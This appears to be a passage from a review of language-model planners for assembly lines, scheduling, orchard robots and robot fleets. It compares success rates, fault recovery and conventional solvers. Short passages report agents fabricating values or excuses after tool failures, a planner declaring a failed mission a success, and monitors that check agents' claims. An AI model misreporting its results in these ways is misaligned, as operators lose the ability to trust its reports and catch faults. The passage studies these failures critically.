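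The scores for picking up the right part or tool are less encouraging. Of the 242 subtasks that involve picking something up, 89.71% had the right object with one example and 86.94% with two. The paper's conclusion puts the second figure above 96%, which contradicts its table. With two examples, about 32 subtasks had the wrong object, but the experts marked only about 12 of all 419 subtasks as wrong, so they must have accepted some in which the robot would have picked up the wrong object.

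Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the knowledge agent, every score fell to zero. Without the scene graph, 21.99% of subtasks were still correct, but no locations, objects or complete plans were. This is unsurprising, because a language model has no other way to learn how a company assembles its connector or which shelf holds the tool. The test shows that the planner needs this information, but not that it needs a knowledge graph. Showing that would require comparing the graph with something simpler, such as putting the process document straight into the prompt. The researchers give no scores for the system without its line-balancing agent, and only argue that its plans would ignore the limits of the stations.

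### The physical trial and changeover time

Zhang and colleagues then ran the valve plan on their physical line. Robot arms fetched the parts, fitted the rubber rings, tightened and pressed the components together, and changed their own tools, all without human intervention. The researchers report highly consistent results over multiple trials, but they don't say how many trials they ran, how many valves were assembled correctly or how long the preparation took. The line's units already had fixtures and tools for this family of valves, so nobody had to convert the line from another product. The trials are good evidence that a written instruction can be turned into robot motion for one product. The researchers report no measurement to support the claim that AssemPlanner makes deployment more efficient.

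Researchers have suggested for some years that language models could help factories adapt faster. *Large Language Model-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Vogel-Heuser and Kovalenko, 2024) showed agents distributing machining programs among themselves in a case study. The natural measure of how fast a factory adapts would be changeover time, the interval between the last good product of the old type and the first good one of the new type. But the trials that do report a time cover only part of the changeover.

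*Dynamic Task Adaptation for Multi-Robot Manufacturing Systems with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to planning a line for a new product. It simulated a robot's failure 20 times and had a language model give some of the failed robot's tasks to another robot. The model eventually found a valid assignment every time, after 19.36 seconds on average. The times ranged from 8.73 to 34.9 seconds, assuming that the paper's table has swapped the labels "min" and "max". The first attempt was valid in 12 of the 20 trials. Errors in the others included sending the robot to places it could not reach. The trials tested only a switch from one plan to another, with both robots already installed and described to the model.

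Producing that description can take longer than the planning. In *IMR-LLM*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their planner on three real robot arms that place workpieces on conveyor belts. An expert spent about 15 minutes describing the scene by hand before the planner could start. The researchers checked the planner's output in simulation before running it on the robots.

*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) cites a report from Siemens that PepsiCo raised throughput by 20% and cut capital expenditure by 10–15% by using agents to reconfigure the plant and simulation to validate the changes. These are the supplier's own figures, and they do not show how long a changeover took or how much of the gain came from the agents rather than the simulation.

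Even a measured time saving might matter less than it seems. *A batch production scheduling problem in a reconfigurable hybrid manufacturing-remanufacturing system* (2025) reports that, in one scheduling model, halving the reconfiguration time shortened the whole production run by about 5.6%. The benefit should be larger in a plant that changes products more often. Engineers can also plan the next product while the line is still making the current one. Faster planning then brings the new product forward, but shortening the stoppage requires faster physical changes and testing.

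### What conventional planners and schedulers do better

Language models have only recently become able to do the planning themselves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in a formal language that specifies the permitted actions, the starting state and the goal. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The results varied greatly by type of problem. In one group of 45 problems, Gemini solved all of them and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in another group of 45, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

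Conventional programs still have some advantages that matter on an assembly line. They guarantee that any plan they return is valid for the problem as written, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan from a language model through a separate checker. Conventional programs also typically finish within seconds on a single processor core and use far less energy. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, but conventional programs are still clearly better at finding the shortest one. The test also did not cover actions with durations, which are central to line balancing.

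It is sensible to have the language model describe the problem and a conventional program solve it, as Su and colleagues do in IMR-LLM. The model reads the instruction, lists the operations, assigns each one to a robot and orders the operations for each workpiece. Software then draws a graph with an arrow between operations that must follow one another and an undirected line between any two that need the same robot or machine. A schedule gives each of these lines a direction without creating a loop, in which operations would wait for each other forever. IMR-LLM chooses the directions by a simple first-in, first-out rule.

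The researchers tested this in simulation on 50 tasks adapted from real production lines. On the complex ones, with up to seven robots and 24 operations, the system succeeded in 68% of cases with GPT-4o. The success rate was zero when GPT-4o ordered the operations itself, and 36% when it listed the dependencies between operations and software built the schedule from them. A current model would probably order operations better, but the comparison shows how much even a crude scheduler can help. Most of the system's remaining failures were the model's errors, such as assigning an operation to a robot that could not reach the workpiece.

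For harder scheduling problems, engineers often use constraint programming. They write the decisions, rules and objective as a program, and a general-purpose solver searches for the best solution. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tests whether language models can write these programs for six problems, from a bottling line to an automated warehouse. On the four simpler problems, the models nearly always formulated the rules correctly, but many of the programs failed because of coding errors. When a model was called directly, 14.8% of its programs ran correctly at the first attempt. With several agents and a searchable copy of the solver's documentation, 59.3% did. The agents succeeded on 80.6% of attempts at the four simpler problems, but on only three of 18 attempts at the two harder warehouse problems.

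Given the researchers' own correct programs for the four simpler problems, IBM's CP Optimizer found the best possible schedule in 0.1 to 20 seconds and proved that no better one exists. One of these problems had 139 transport jobs, far more than the valve line's 12 operations. AssemPlanner's line-balancing agent can't prove that its plan is the best possible.

Language models can also write the solver. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave Claude models a scheduling problem with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. In the best session, the agent found that the machines were idle about 90% of the time while the jobs were almost always busy. It switched from improving a complete schedule step by step to setting a target finishing time and searching for a schedule that met it,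 with no two jobs needing the same machine at once. Then it lowered the target and repeated the search. The session took 102 minutes and cost about $10.

On ten problems of this type, with the same computing budget for each program, the agent's solver came within 1.8% of the theoretical minimum, while the commercial solvers CP Optimizer and Hexaly ended between 2.4% and 5.8% above it. Commercial solvers can therefore no longer be assumed to be better on very large problems. The language model wrote a conventional search program rather than the schedules themselves, and an engineer can run that program again on similar problems. A separate checker verified each result.

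Results also varied between sessions. The best published schedule for a smaller problem, with 500 operations, took 412 time units. Twelve sessions on that problem produced schedules of 404 to 479 time units, and only two beat the published one. On one set of problems with transport robots, in which processing takes much longer than travel, CP Optimizer was still better than the solver the agent had written.

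## Running a production line with feedback

AssemPlanner finishes its plan before the first robot arm moves. The planner in the block factory instead chooses one step at a time and waits for the result before choosing the next, which takes at least one call to the language model per step. To test whether this lets the line recover from faults, Köhle and colleagues gave it nine production tasks, three of them with a hidden fault.

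### One turn of the loop

Suppose the conveyor has just carried a plate to an assembly station. The factory's software reports the move over MQTT, a messaging standard in which programs post messages to named topics that other programs subscribe to. The tracking program uses the message to update its record of the line. The filter removes the calls that are now impossible, the new record goes to the top of the prompt, and the model picks the next skill, probably loading the plate into the station. When that skill finishes, another message starts the next turn.

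With the record, the model does not have to retrace all its past actions to work out where each plate is. The record also makes the prompts long. Between 92% and 98% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) were input, because the model rereads the factory's state and recent history to produce each short call.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

Köhle and colleagues compared three arrangements of the planner. In the first, a coordinator runs the conveyor and sends written tasks to six specialist agents, one for each module around the belt. In the second, the six agents are peers. Each controls its own module and the stretch of belt in front of it, and messages the next agent when it passes a plate on. In the third and simplest, a single agent has every tool on the line.

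All the arrangements used Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, running on one workstation graphics card. Each arrangement attempted each task ten times. The table gives the number of successful runs and the average time.

| Task | Fewest calls | Coordinator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 18 | 10, 71 s | 10, 196 s | 10, 94 s |
| 2. Five different blocks | 18 | 10, 70 s | 10, 192 s | 10, 77 s |
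| 3. Two assembly stations, one block rotated | 20 | 10, 83 s | 10, 153 s | 10, 72 s |
| 4. As 3, with an empty magazine to refill | 21 | 10, 164 s | 10, 291 s | 10, 48 s |
| 5. As 3, with one defective block | 41 | 10, 141 s | 10, 468 s | 10, 160 s |
| 6. Two orders at once | 36 | 9, 231 s | 10, 442 s | 10, 151 s |
| 7. Every block at one station defective | 18 | 2, 1,050 s | 9, 421 s | 10, 227 s |
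| 8. Station reports blocks it never placed | 18 | 7, 426 s | 10, 344 s | 10, 216 s |
| 9. Belt reports a move that never happened | 21 | 10, 272 s | 5, 673 s | 4, 426 s |
| All tasks | | 87%, 279 s | 93%, 353 s | 93%, 163 s |

The overall solve rates of 87%, 93% and 93% depend heavily on the six ordinary tasks, which a conventional program could also handle. On the three tasks with hidden faults, the coordinator succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, while the peers and the single agent each succeeded in 24.

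The single agent was the fastest on average because it exchanged no messages with other agents. The peers were the slowest, partly because several of them shared the same graphics card.

In the published results, a successful coordinator run on task 6 used only 32 calls, although the stated minimum is 36. Either the minimum is wrong or the run skipped some steps and was still counted as successful.

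### Where each arrangement got stuck

In task 7, the first assembly station has defective blocks, and the second has good blocks of the same types. In eight of ten runs, the coordinator never switched to the second station and kept sending the plate between the first station and inspection. The single agent switched every time. In its written reasoning for one run, it suggested trying the other station "just in case edge 1 is producing defective blocks".

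The difference may be due to the coordinator's prompt, which specifies which station handles each type of block and what to do after an inspection. The coordinator therefore had to depart from its routing rules to use the other station. The specialists' prompts listed what each magazine contained.

Köhle and colleagues report that the failed runs timed out after about 1,050 seconds (17.5 minutes) and that their averages cover only successful runs. Both could be true, because the two successful runs took 258 and 292 calls, or between 17 and 20 minutes at four seconds per call. A factory would be unlikely to count those two runs as successes, since a coordinator that switched stations promptly could have finished more than a dozen ordinary orders in that time.

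The blocked belt in task 9 reversed the ranking. MovePlate reports success on one clockwise segment even though the plate doesn't move. The coordinator found the detour in all ten runs by sending the plate counter-clockwise, while the single agent succeeded only four times. The single agent kept retrying the same stretch of belt and used about a million tokens per run, more than ten times its usual number for a simple order. The more convincing of Köhle and colleagues' two explanations is that the coordinator only had to route plates and delegate tasks, whereas the single agent was also handling assembly, inspection and recycling in the same growing prompt. They also credit the coordinator's view of the whole transport network, but the single agent had the same view.

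Each peer agent saw only part of the job and could message only certain others, so the agent that noticed the stuck plate had to pass the diagnosis along a chain before another agent could change the route. Five of the peers' ten runs failed. Köhle and colleagues suggest giving the peers a shared memory or a way to broadcast to all agents.

### What ten runs can show

Ten successes in ten runs do not show that the coordinator always finds the detour. A coordinator with a true success rate of 74% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the result is compatible with one that fails on about one blocked belt in four.

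The overall difference between 87% and 93% is six runs out of 90 and could easily be chance. The differences on single tasks are less likely to be. If the coordinator and the single agent were equally good at task 7, a split as uneven as two against ten would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. A split as uneven as the coordinator's ten against the peers' five on the belt would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is weaker evidence, especially since the study makes many such comparisons.

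The main limitation is that all ten runs of a task repeat the same fault in the same place, and more runs would not remove it. The experiments covered one blocked segment, one broken station and one batch of bad blocks, with one language model and one set of prompts for each arrangement. Different wording in the coordinator's routing rules might have changed the result of task 7 completely.

The study also doesn't compare the language model with a conventional program. Köhle and colleagues argue that engineers cannot list silent faults in advance. That is true of faults in general but less true of these three. A program could compare each plate's measured position with its expected one, mark the segment as blocked when they differ, and search for another route. This would deal with any single blocked segment on the belt. A rule to change stations after two failed inspections would solve task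 7. The case for a language model depends on faults that no such general rule covers, and the study didn't test any.

### Where the record gets its data

An agent can diagnose the blocked belt only if something contradicts the false report of success. The paper gives two descriptions of where the tracking program gets its information. In the concept, the program builds its record from skill results, so a successful MovePlate changes the plate's recorded position. The implementation is described differently, with the simulation publishing an event whenever its own state changes.

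In task 9, if the tracking program relied on skill results, its record would repeat the conveyor's error and show the plate at its destination. If it relied on the simulation, the record would show the plate still at its starting point, and the model would only have to detect that the plate hadn't moved. The simulation is the more likely source, since the filter also reads its state. In that case, the planner had the equivalent of a perfect sensor on every segment of the belt, and the coordinator's ten successes show that it can act on correct information about a fault.

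Köhle and colleagues measured the value of the record by removing it from the single agent's prompt. The overall solve rate fell from 93% to 88%. Successes on the blocked belt fell from four to two, and on tasks 7 and 8 from ten to nine. They conclude that the record is critical for reliable diagnosis, but the overall drop was only about five runs in 90, and a repeat might not show it. The test may also understate what the record contributes, because the agent could still infer from the missing "load" tool that the plate had not arrived, assuming the filter stayed on.

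A fault on a physical belt would often trigger an error. If the PLC program behind MovePlate waits for a sensor at the destination, a stuck plate makes the program time out and return an error. The fault is silent if the skill runs on a timer, like the Stuttgart command that drives a conveyor forward for 13 seconds, or if the sensor is stuck and always detects a plate. Any record that uses that sensor will also be wrong. To detect the fault, the plant needs a measurement that does not depend on the failed part, such as a camera above the belt or a tag reader at the next station.

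The broken assembly station in task 8 is more realistic in this respect because many lines already include product inspection. Finding an empty plate at inspection contradicts the assembly station's report and requires no extra equipment.

Experiments with software agents support the emphasis on sensors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into the tools of six language models in 1,920 trials, with tasks such as managing files and booking travel. When a tool returned an error message, the models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. A model can detect some wrong values using what it knows, for example when a reported fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity. A false "success" from a conveyor looks the same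 as a true one, so a planner with no other information would probably do worse.

Kraishan added a line to two models' prompts telling them to check every result, but they detected no more faults than before. Requiring a measurement worked better in *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents in computer-aided design software. When the agents had to measure the result before declaring a task finished, undetected failures fell from 22 to 5 in 156 attempts.

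The problem also affects what an agent tells its operator. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents gave a dishonest answer after 10–25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. They made up either a value or an excuse for not giving one. Whether the tool had signalled its failure mattered most. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces such answers to when the agent first accepts faulty data, before it has retried anything. A separate monitor that checked the agent's claims against the tools' output made such answers less common.

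This suggests that on a production line, conventional software should compare the plate's expected and detected positions. After each MovePlate, it can read an independent sensor and write any mismatch into the record, such as "expected at station 1, detected at station 0". The planner then receives a signalled fault, the kind models in Kraishan's trials usually noticed.

### Decisions that can wait four seconds

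The coordinator took about four seconds per call on its simplest order. The single agent took 2.3 seconds per call on task 4 (48 seconds for 21 calls), while the peers took at least eight on task 1. Köhle and colleagues ran the model on a local computer because varying network delays and server load in a cloud service would have distorted their measurements. A plant that uses a cloud service will have those network and server delays. On a physical line, the time the machines take to move must also be added.

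A four-second delay is acceptable for choosing the next station, sending a rejected plate to recycling or deciding which of two orders goes first, because a plate can wait on the belt without harm. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider cloud models suitable for chemical and other process plants where each decision can take tens of seconds, as in batch production. They rule out language models where the plant must react within milliseconds. The PLC should stop the belt when a plate reaches a sensor, and protective stops must not depend on the planner.

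Between these extremes, whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the line does during the wait. The planner can take four seconds to choose a route if the plate is standing still, but not if it is moving towards the junction. Engineers can often make time by adding a place where plates stop, or by having the planner choose the route while the plate is still in the previous station.

The delay also limits output. The single agent took 151 seconds for two simultaneous orders, about twice its time for one, so handling them together saved almost no time. At 71 seconds per order, the coordinator could start and finish about 50 plates an hour, however fast the machines were. That may be enough for small batches of varied products, but a fixed program would be better for long runs of one product.

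### Ending a retry loop

A planner that retries forever blocks the line, so one safeguard is to watch for repetition. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, count three or more identical calls in a row as a livelock, a state in which a program stays busy without making progress. In one of their four tasks, which only required calculating an average from a file, Llama 3.1 found the answer and then repeated the calculation until it reached the turn limit. Yu, Carroll and Bentley propose a supervising program that keeps its own record of progress and can force the agent to stop. They tested it only by replaying recordings of unsafe actions, so its ability to stop loops is untested.

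This rule would have missed the coordinator's loop in the block factory, which cycled between assembly and inspection without making the same call three times in a row. It would also miss most loops in Kraishan's trials. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5–22.2% of trials, but with identical parameters in only 0.8–1.8%. A broader rule that ignores the parameters would be no better on a production line, because normal orders would trigger it. Every five-block order calls Insert five times.

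A limit on the total number of calls is cruder but more dependable. On the six ordinary tasks, no successful run used more than 1.7 times the stated minimum. A limit of twice the minimum would therefore have interrupted none of those runs, and it would have stopped the coordinator's loop in task 7 after 36 calls, or about two and a half minutes. But it would also have cut off many slow recoveries, including all seven of the coordinator's successes with the broken assembly station and all four of the single agent's successes on the blocked belt. Whether that is a loss depends on how quickly an operator could have solved the problem.

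Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting retries by counting repeated failures of the same kind, so that a model trying different ideas gets more attempts than one repeating the same mistake. In their design, a separate program checks each proposed action and returns the reason if it rejects one, and the model may try again only within a fixed budget. The block factory could apply this to inspection results. After two failed inspections of plates from one assembly station, the filter would remove that station's tools, and the planner would have to use the other station.

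Some actions are dangerous to retry even once, such as Insert after the connection has failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a simple remedy for software agents, in which a program around the tool allows a retry only after checking that the intended effect hasn't already occurred. On the block line, this check again requires a sensor that can detect a block on the plate.

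When the retry budget runs out, Vyas and colleagues' system hands control to a fallback that engineers have programmed in advance. For the block factory, such a program might let the current skill finish, hold all new orders, move the affected plate to the recycling station and call an operator. It has to work from whatever state the planner has left, even if plates are in unusual places and stations are half loaded. It also needs a correct record, because a fallback that relies on the conveyor's false report will send the plate down the same blocked belt. The safest fallback may therefore be to stop everything and wait for a person.

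### Trials and deployments in 2026

No physical trial has yet repeated Köhle and colleagues' test with real silent faults. The Stuttgart test used events from a physical line but did not measure recovery. Few researchers have studied recovery even in simulation. In the survey by Henkel and colleagues, only 30 of 88 systems showed any robustness to disturbances, and most were not shown to keep working after part of the system failed.

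In October 2026, Siemens presented a production-planning agent for its electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, and claimed cost savings of "up to 20 percent". When new orders arrive, the agent generates several production scenarios and shows human planners how each would affect performance measures, according to Innovation Post's *Siemens, processi più efficienti e flessibili con l'AI e i digital twin*. A digital twin of the plant then tests the proposals before anyone implements them. cash.ch's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren* adds that a person makes the final decision in dialogue with the agents.

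This is the kind of work a language-model planner does, in a real factory, but it operates at the level of schedules and does not choose skills while machines run. The announcement does not mention recovery from faults. RTTNews' *Siemens Partners With NVIDIA On AI-driven Factories* (2026) describes the 20% as potential savings, and Siemens gives no baseline or measurement period. A second headline figure, an 85% reduction in engineering effort, comes from preparing production virtually, for example by training inspection cameras on generated images of circuit boards.

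In an April press release, Siemens (2026) also described a wheeled humanoid robot at the same plant that moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90% for picking and placing. The figures come from operation in a real factory, but the companies that sell the technology reported them. If the rate was close to 90% and applied to each container, up to six containers an hour would have needed another attempt or a person's help. The test measured how well the robot handled containers, not whether a language model can run a line. In November, Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026) described another Erlangen robot, which unpacks incoming goods, as still under development.

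The Brazilian glass manufacturer Vivix has a longer record of daily use. Siemens (2026) reports that Vivix cut the time needed to resolve production problems by 85% with nearly 30 applications that connect data from its machines and business software. Vivix also has an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models, but the 85% figure covers all the applications, so the assistant's share of the improvement is unknown.

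## Planning missions for farm robots and fleets

In the block factory, a plate can be in only a few places, so the planner never has to work out distances. On a farm, most of the planning problem is about position and distance. The planner has to decide which trees or rows the robot should visit, and in what order, so that it gets back before its battery runs out.

### From a sentence to a mission

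A grower might type "take a thermal image of the pistachio trees on the east side, and measure carbon dioxide at any that look stressed". This command leaves out most of the information the robot needs, so the planner has to find it elsewhere.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's orchard planner gets its information from the task list and the farm file described earlier. The farm file is in GeoJSON, a text format for points, lines and areas on a map, so it can mark the field boundary as well as the trees. GPT-4o picks the trees that match the request and puts a condition before each carbon dioxide measurement. The robot then visits the trees in the order the model listed them, so the model determines most of the route unless other software changes it.

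GPT-4o had to find the trees "on the east side" by comparing long coordinates as text. A few lines of conventional code could do this without error, but the model had no such program to call.

### Tests in a pistachio orchard

Zuzuárregui and Carpin gave the planner 11 requests and checked by hand whether each mission matched the request. Every mission had the correct format and a path the robot could drive. All five requests that involved no spatial reasoning succeeded, including one with 16 tasks and five conditions. Another request, "take 2 pictures of nearby trees", needed rewording because the model kept planning two pictures of a single tree when the researchers wanted one picture each of two trees. The wording was ambiguous, and a grower might not notice the difference until the robot came back.

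Five of the six requests that involved space failed. The model often mistook the shape or orientation of the farm. When the researchers asked it to trace the four corners of the plot, its path was close to the outline but wrong. The sixth request was to sample as many trees as possible within 100 metres of travel. The model chose trees spanning only about 17 metres, which the researchers counted as correct but "extremely suboptimal".

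Newer models probably handle compass directions better than this one, from May 2024, but the mistake is avoidable with any model. The planner could send a map program a condition such as "east of the middle of the plot" and get back the matching trees. A person can also check that condition more easily than a list of coordinates. (*As You Wish* adds formal verification to the planner, which the next section covers.)

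*One For All* extended the planner to a Kinova robot arm with a camera above its gripper, mounted on a small farm vehicle. The model received the task lists of both the arm and the wheeled Husky, and it chose the right robot for almost every request. Seven of ten missions matched the request. This score covers only the plan, so a "successful" request to pick a pistachio does not mean that the arm picked one.

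One of the three failures was on a request to turn the gripper left from its current position. Another was on a conditional mission for the Husky that had passed in the earlier tests. Since those tests, the researchers had switched to a later version of GPT-4o, revised the schema and added the second robot's file to the prompt. Any of these changes could have caused the new failure. A farm that relied on such a planner would have to repeat its test missions after every change, including updates by the model's supplier.

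The model also could not generate a series of camera positions for photographing an object from all sides, because it could not reason correctly about how the arm's joints rotate. The researchers moved this job into conventional software and made it available to the model as a single task. Requests that used the task then succeeded.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In *Towards Human-Robot Interaction in Agriculture Using Large Language Models*, Rathy, Brandal and Khaksar compared four kinds of prompt at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. They gave the model five attempts with each prompt to move a robot in a triangle through a simulated maize field, using commands such as drive(2) and turn(90).

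A direct instruction succeeded all five times. So did a prompt that gave the model the reasoning that the triangle has three equal sides and needs 120-degree turns. A prompt with worked examples succeeded only once, and one that combined examples with reasoning succeeded three times. The examples showed other shapes, such as a square, and the model often copied their 90-degree turns. A robot that drives three two-metre sides with 90-degree turns ends up two metres from its starting point, which is nearly three maize rows at 75-centimetre spacing.

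The paper's abstract describes the combined prompt as reliable, but these results contradict that. With five attempts each, the gap between three successes and five could easily be chance, and a triangle requires no knowledge of the field. Still, the result contrasts usefully with AssemPlanner, where worked examples from similar assembly jobs made the plans much better. A farm's requests vary more, so an example that suits one request may mislead the model on the next.

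### Routing on a limited battery

Visiting as many trees as possible before the battery runs out is an orienteering problem. Each tree has a value, and the robot must collect as much value as it can while still reaching its end point within an energy budget. In an orchard, the energy needed for each stretch of the route is uncertain, which makes the problem stochastic.

This is hard to do by intuition, as a small example shows. A charger stands on a track between the rows. Two trees are 10 and 25 metres west of it, and four are 40, 42, 44 and 46 metres east. The robot can travel 100 metres on a full battery, including the return to the charger.

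A robot that always drives to the nearest remaining tree visits the two in the west. It cannot then reach the eastern group and return, so it goes home with two pictures after 50 metres. A robot that drives straight to the eastern group gets four pictures in 92 metres. No route does better, since adding even the nearest western tree would bring the distance to 112 metres. GPT-4o's explanations of its plans in the orchard tests described a greedy strategy, like that of the first robot.

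A program can instantly check all 64 possible selections from six trees. With 40 trees, there are about a trillion selections, even ignoring their order, so solvers for real orchards need more efficient search methods.

Suppose soft ground raises consumption by 10%. The 92-metre route then uses as much energy as 101 metres on firm ground, and the robot stops just short of the charger. If a solver on the robot measures consumption along the way, it can skip the last tree and bring the robot home with three pictures.

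Zuzuárregui and Carpin added a solver of this kind to their system and compared it with GPT-4o alone and with an offline optimiser, which fixes the whole route in advance. The table gives averages over 100 trials on benchmark problems. The reward is the total value of the trees visited, and a failure is a mission that exceeds its budget.

| Trees | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with online solver | Offline optimiser |
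|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.095, 4% failed | 2.092, 11% failed | 3.414, 12% failed |
| 30 | 2.531, 10% failed | 5.592, 9% failed | 6.973, 10% failed |
| 40 | 2.710, 13% failed | 5.785, 7% failed | 8.843, 10% failed |

With 30 and 40 trees, the online solver more than doubled the reward and slightly lowered the failure rate. With 20 trees, it did not increase the reward, and seven more missions failed in 100 trials, which might be chance. The offline optimiser collected the most reward in every case. The researchers had to stop it after ten minutes on the larger problems, while the online solver answers in milliseconds. Ten minutes is acceptable before a mission that lasts hours, so a farm could use the optimiser to plan the route in advance and the online solver to adjust it during the mission.

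A 7% failure rate would still leave a robot that goes out every day stranded about twice a month. Solvers for this problem can plan within a chosen limit on the probability of failure, so a grower could set a stricter limit and have the robot reach fewer trees.

The researchers also showed the solver working on the Husky in their pistachio orchard. The model had planned to visit more trees than the battery allowed, and the solver shortened the list so that the robot reached its end point. A current language model might choose better routes than GPT-4o, but the solver would still have the advantage of running on the robot, where it can respond to the battery level after the connection is lost.

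### Dividing jobs among several robots

Both orchard planners send one robot on each mission. The evidence on fleets comes mostly from simulations and one set of trials in an office park, and none of it comes from real farms.

A fleet needs a rule for assigning jobs to robots, and giving each job to the nearest robot can work badly. Suppose robot A is at the start of a track, robot B is 30 metres along it, and there are jobs at 20 and 50 metres. B is nearest to the first job, 10 metres away, but if B takes it, A has to drive 50 metres to the second. If A takes the first job and B the second, each drives 20 metres.

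Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, leave this choice to an optimiser. In their system, SPINE-HT, GPT-4.1 turns a general request into subtasks and marks which ones must wait for others. A program checks that each subtask is possible and returns the reason if it isn't. The optimiser then chooses the assignment with the smallest total cost:

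minimise Σ C(r,t) · X(r,t)

X(r,t) is 1 if robot r gets subtask t and 0 otherwise. C(r,t) is the distance the robot would travel, or a very large number if it lacks the necessary equipment. A robot can have only one subtask at a time and cannot share it with another robot. As the robots work, the model receives their findings and results as text and revises the remaining subtasks.

The researchers ran 16 missions in a busy office park, each with two to four robots from a group of two wheeled robots, a four-legged robot and a drone. One mission was to find a chemical spill and deliver a containment package. Fourteen of the 16 missions (87.5%) succeeded. With so few missions, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%.

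In a separate test on six missions, the researchers removed parts of the system. When GPT-4.1 assigned the robots itself, every mission still succeeded, but the share of subtasks that went to the best robot fell from 90.2% to 80.0% because the model did not account for distance. Without feedback, no mission succeeded. The orchard planner's one-time plans could still work, because a planner with a map of every tree can specify its targets in advance, while SPINE-HT's robots had to explore places that were missing from their map.

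In a failure of a kind also seen in factories, a robot reported that it had not completed a subtask, but the model misread the report and declared the mission a success. SPINE-HT checks whether a subtask is possible, but not whether the subtasks achieve what the user asked for.

### Shared rows, tanks and chargers

Two robots that enter a narrow row from opposite ends cannot pass each other. Path-planning software for fleets prevents this by planning all the routes together, so that no two robots occupy the same place at the same time, but it can only plan routes to the destinations it receives.

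Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, placed such a planner beneath a language model and simulated 20 robots in an indoor space. In three of 13 runs, the model sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had one. In another test, it sent two carriers to the same drop-off point. Before the researchers added a rule to separate such destinations, the two recorded runs each finished eight of nine tasks. Afterwards, three runs each finished all nine. In the one that the paper describes in detail, the destinations were 1.5 metres apart. Other parts of the software had also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers also selected which runs to report and replaced two incomplete ones, so their results can't be used to calculate a success rate.

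In the most worrying case, the path planner reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting position. An earlier replanning step had dropped that robot from the list, so the software never checked it. On a farm, the same fault could lead the software to report a field as fully sprayed when one sprayer had never left the yard. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately, which would make a missing robot obvious.

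Refilling and charging create queues. If a robot works for four hours and charges for one, a single charger can serve five robots, provided they arrive an hour apart. If all five leave together in the morning, they come back together and the last one waits four hours to charge. Sprayers can queue to refill their tanks in the same way, and the nearest sprayer may be the wrong choice for a job if it is almost empty. An optimiser like SPINE-HT's could account for this by adding the detour to refill to the cost C(r,t). None of the fleet experiments described here scored refilling or waiting for a charger.

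### One planner or several

A central planner receives every robot's report, so it can detect when two robots have the same job. But it needs a connection to every robot, and its mistakes can affect the whole fleet.

*Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, Iannoli's master's thesis from Bologna, tested this arrangement on a farm-like task. A single agent controlled ten simulated drones through MCP tools. It had to fly drones close enough to three humidity sensors and a temperature sensor to read them, start irrigation if the average humidity was 57% or less or the temperature was at least 30°C, and then land the drones. Six language models had ten attempts each. GLM 4.7 completed nine, Grok 4.1 Fast five, GPT-5.2 four and DeepSeek V3.2 three. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen3 8B completed none.

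GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine runs but made the correct irrigation decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to skip irrigation that was needed. Since irrigation was necessary about half the time, random guessing would have worked about as well. One line of conventional code could have applied the irrigation rule correctly every time, so the planner should only have to collect the readings and pass them to that code.

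Iannoli also had the models cover an area with and without a route-planning tool, but the two conditions had different criteria for success. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position and land safely, while without it a run could count as a success if a single drone took off and landed inside the area. GPT-5.2's success rates of 20% with the tool and 100% without it are therefore not directly comparable.

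Alternatively, each robot can run its own language model. In *HEROIC* (2026), which does not concern farms, drones and ground robots do this and use ordinary language to tell each other what they find. Such robots can keep replanning when they lose contact, but two of them may then choose the same row. Similarly, the block factory's peer agents often failed to tell each other about a blocked belt. None of these farm and fleet studies compares the two arrangements on the same jobs.

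Robots would also need models small enough to run on board. Tuzov and colleagues tested five such models on a computer with a 16 GB graphics card, using 44 kinds of command. Between 70.0% and 87.3% of their plans passed an automatic check, compared with 89.5% to 93.2% for models running in data centres. Forcing the output into the required format did not reliably help, and it lowered the best local model's score from 87.3% to 19.1%. For future work, Iannoli suggests a mixed arrangement in which a large model on the ground would plan the mission and small models on the drones would make local decisions.

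### When the network fails

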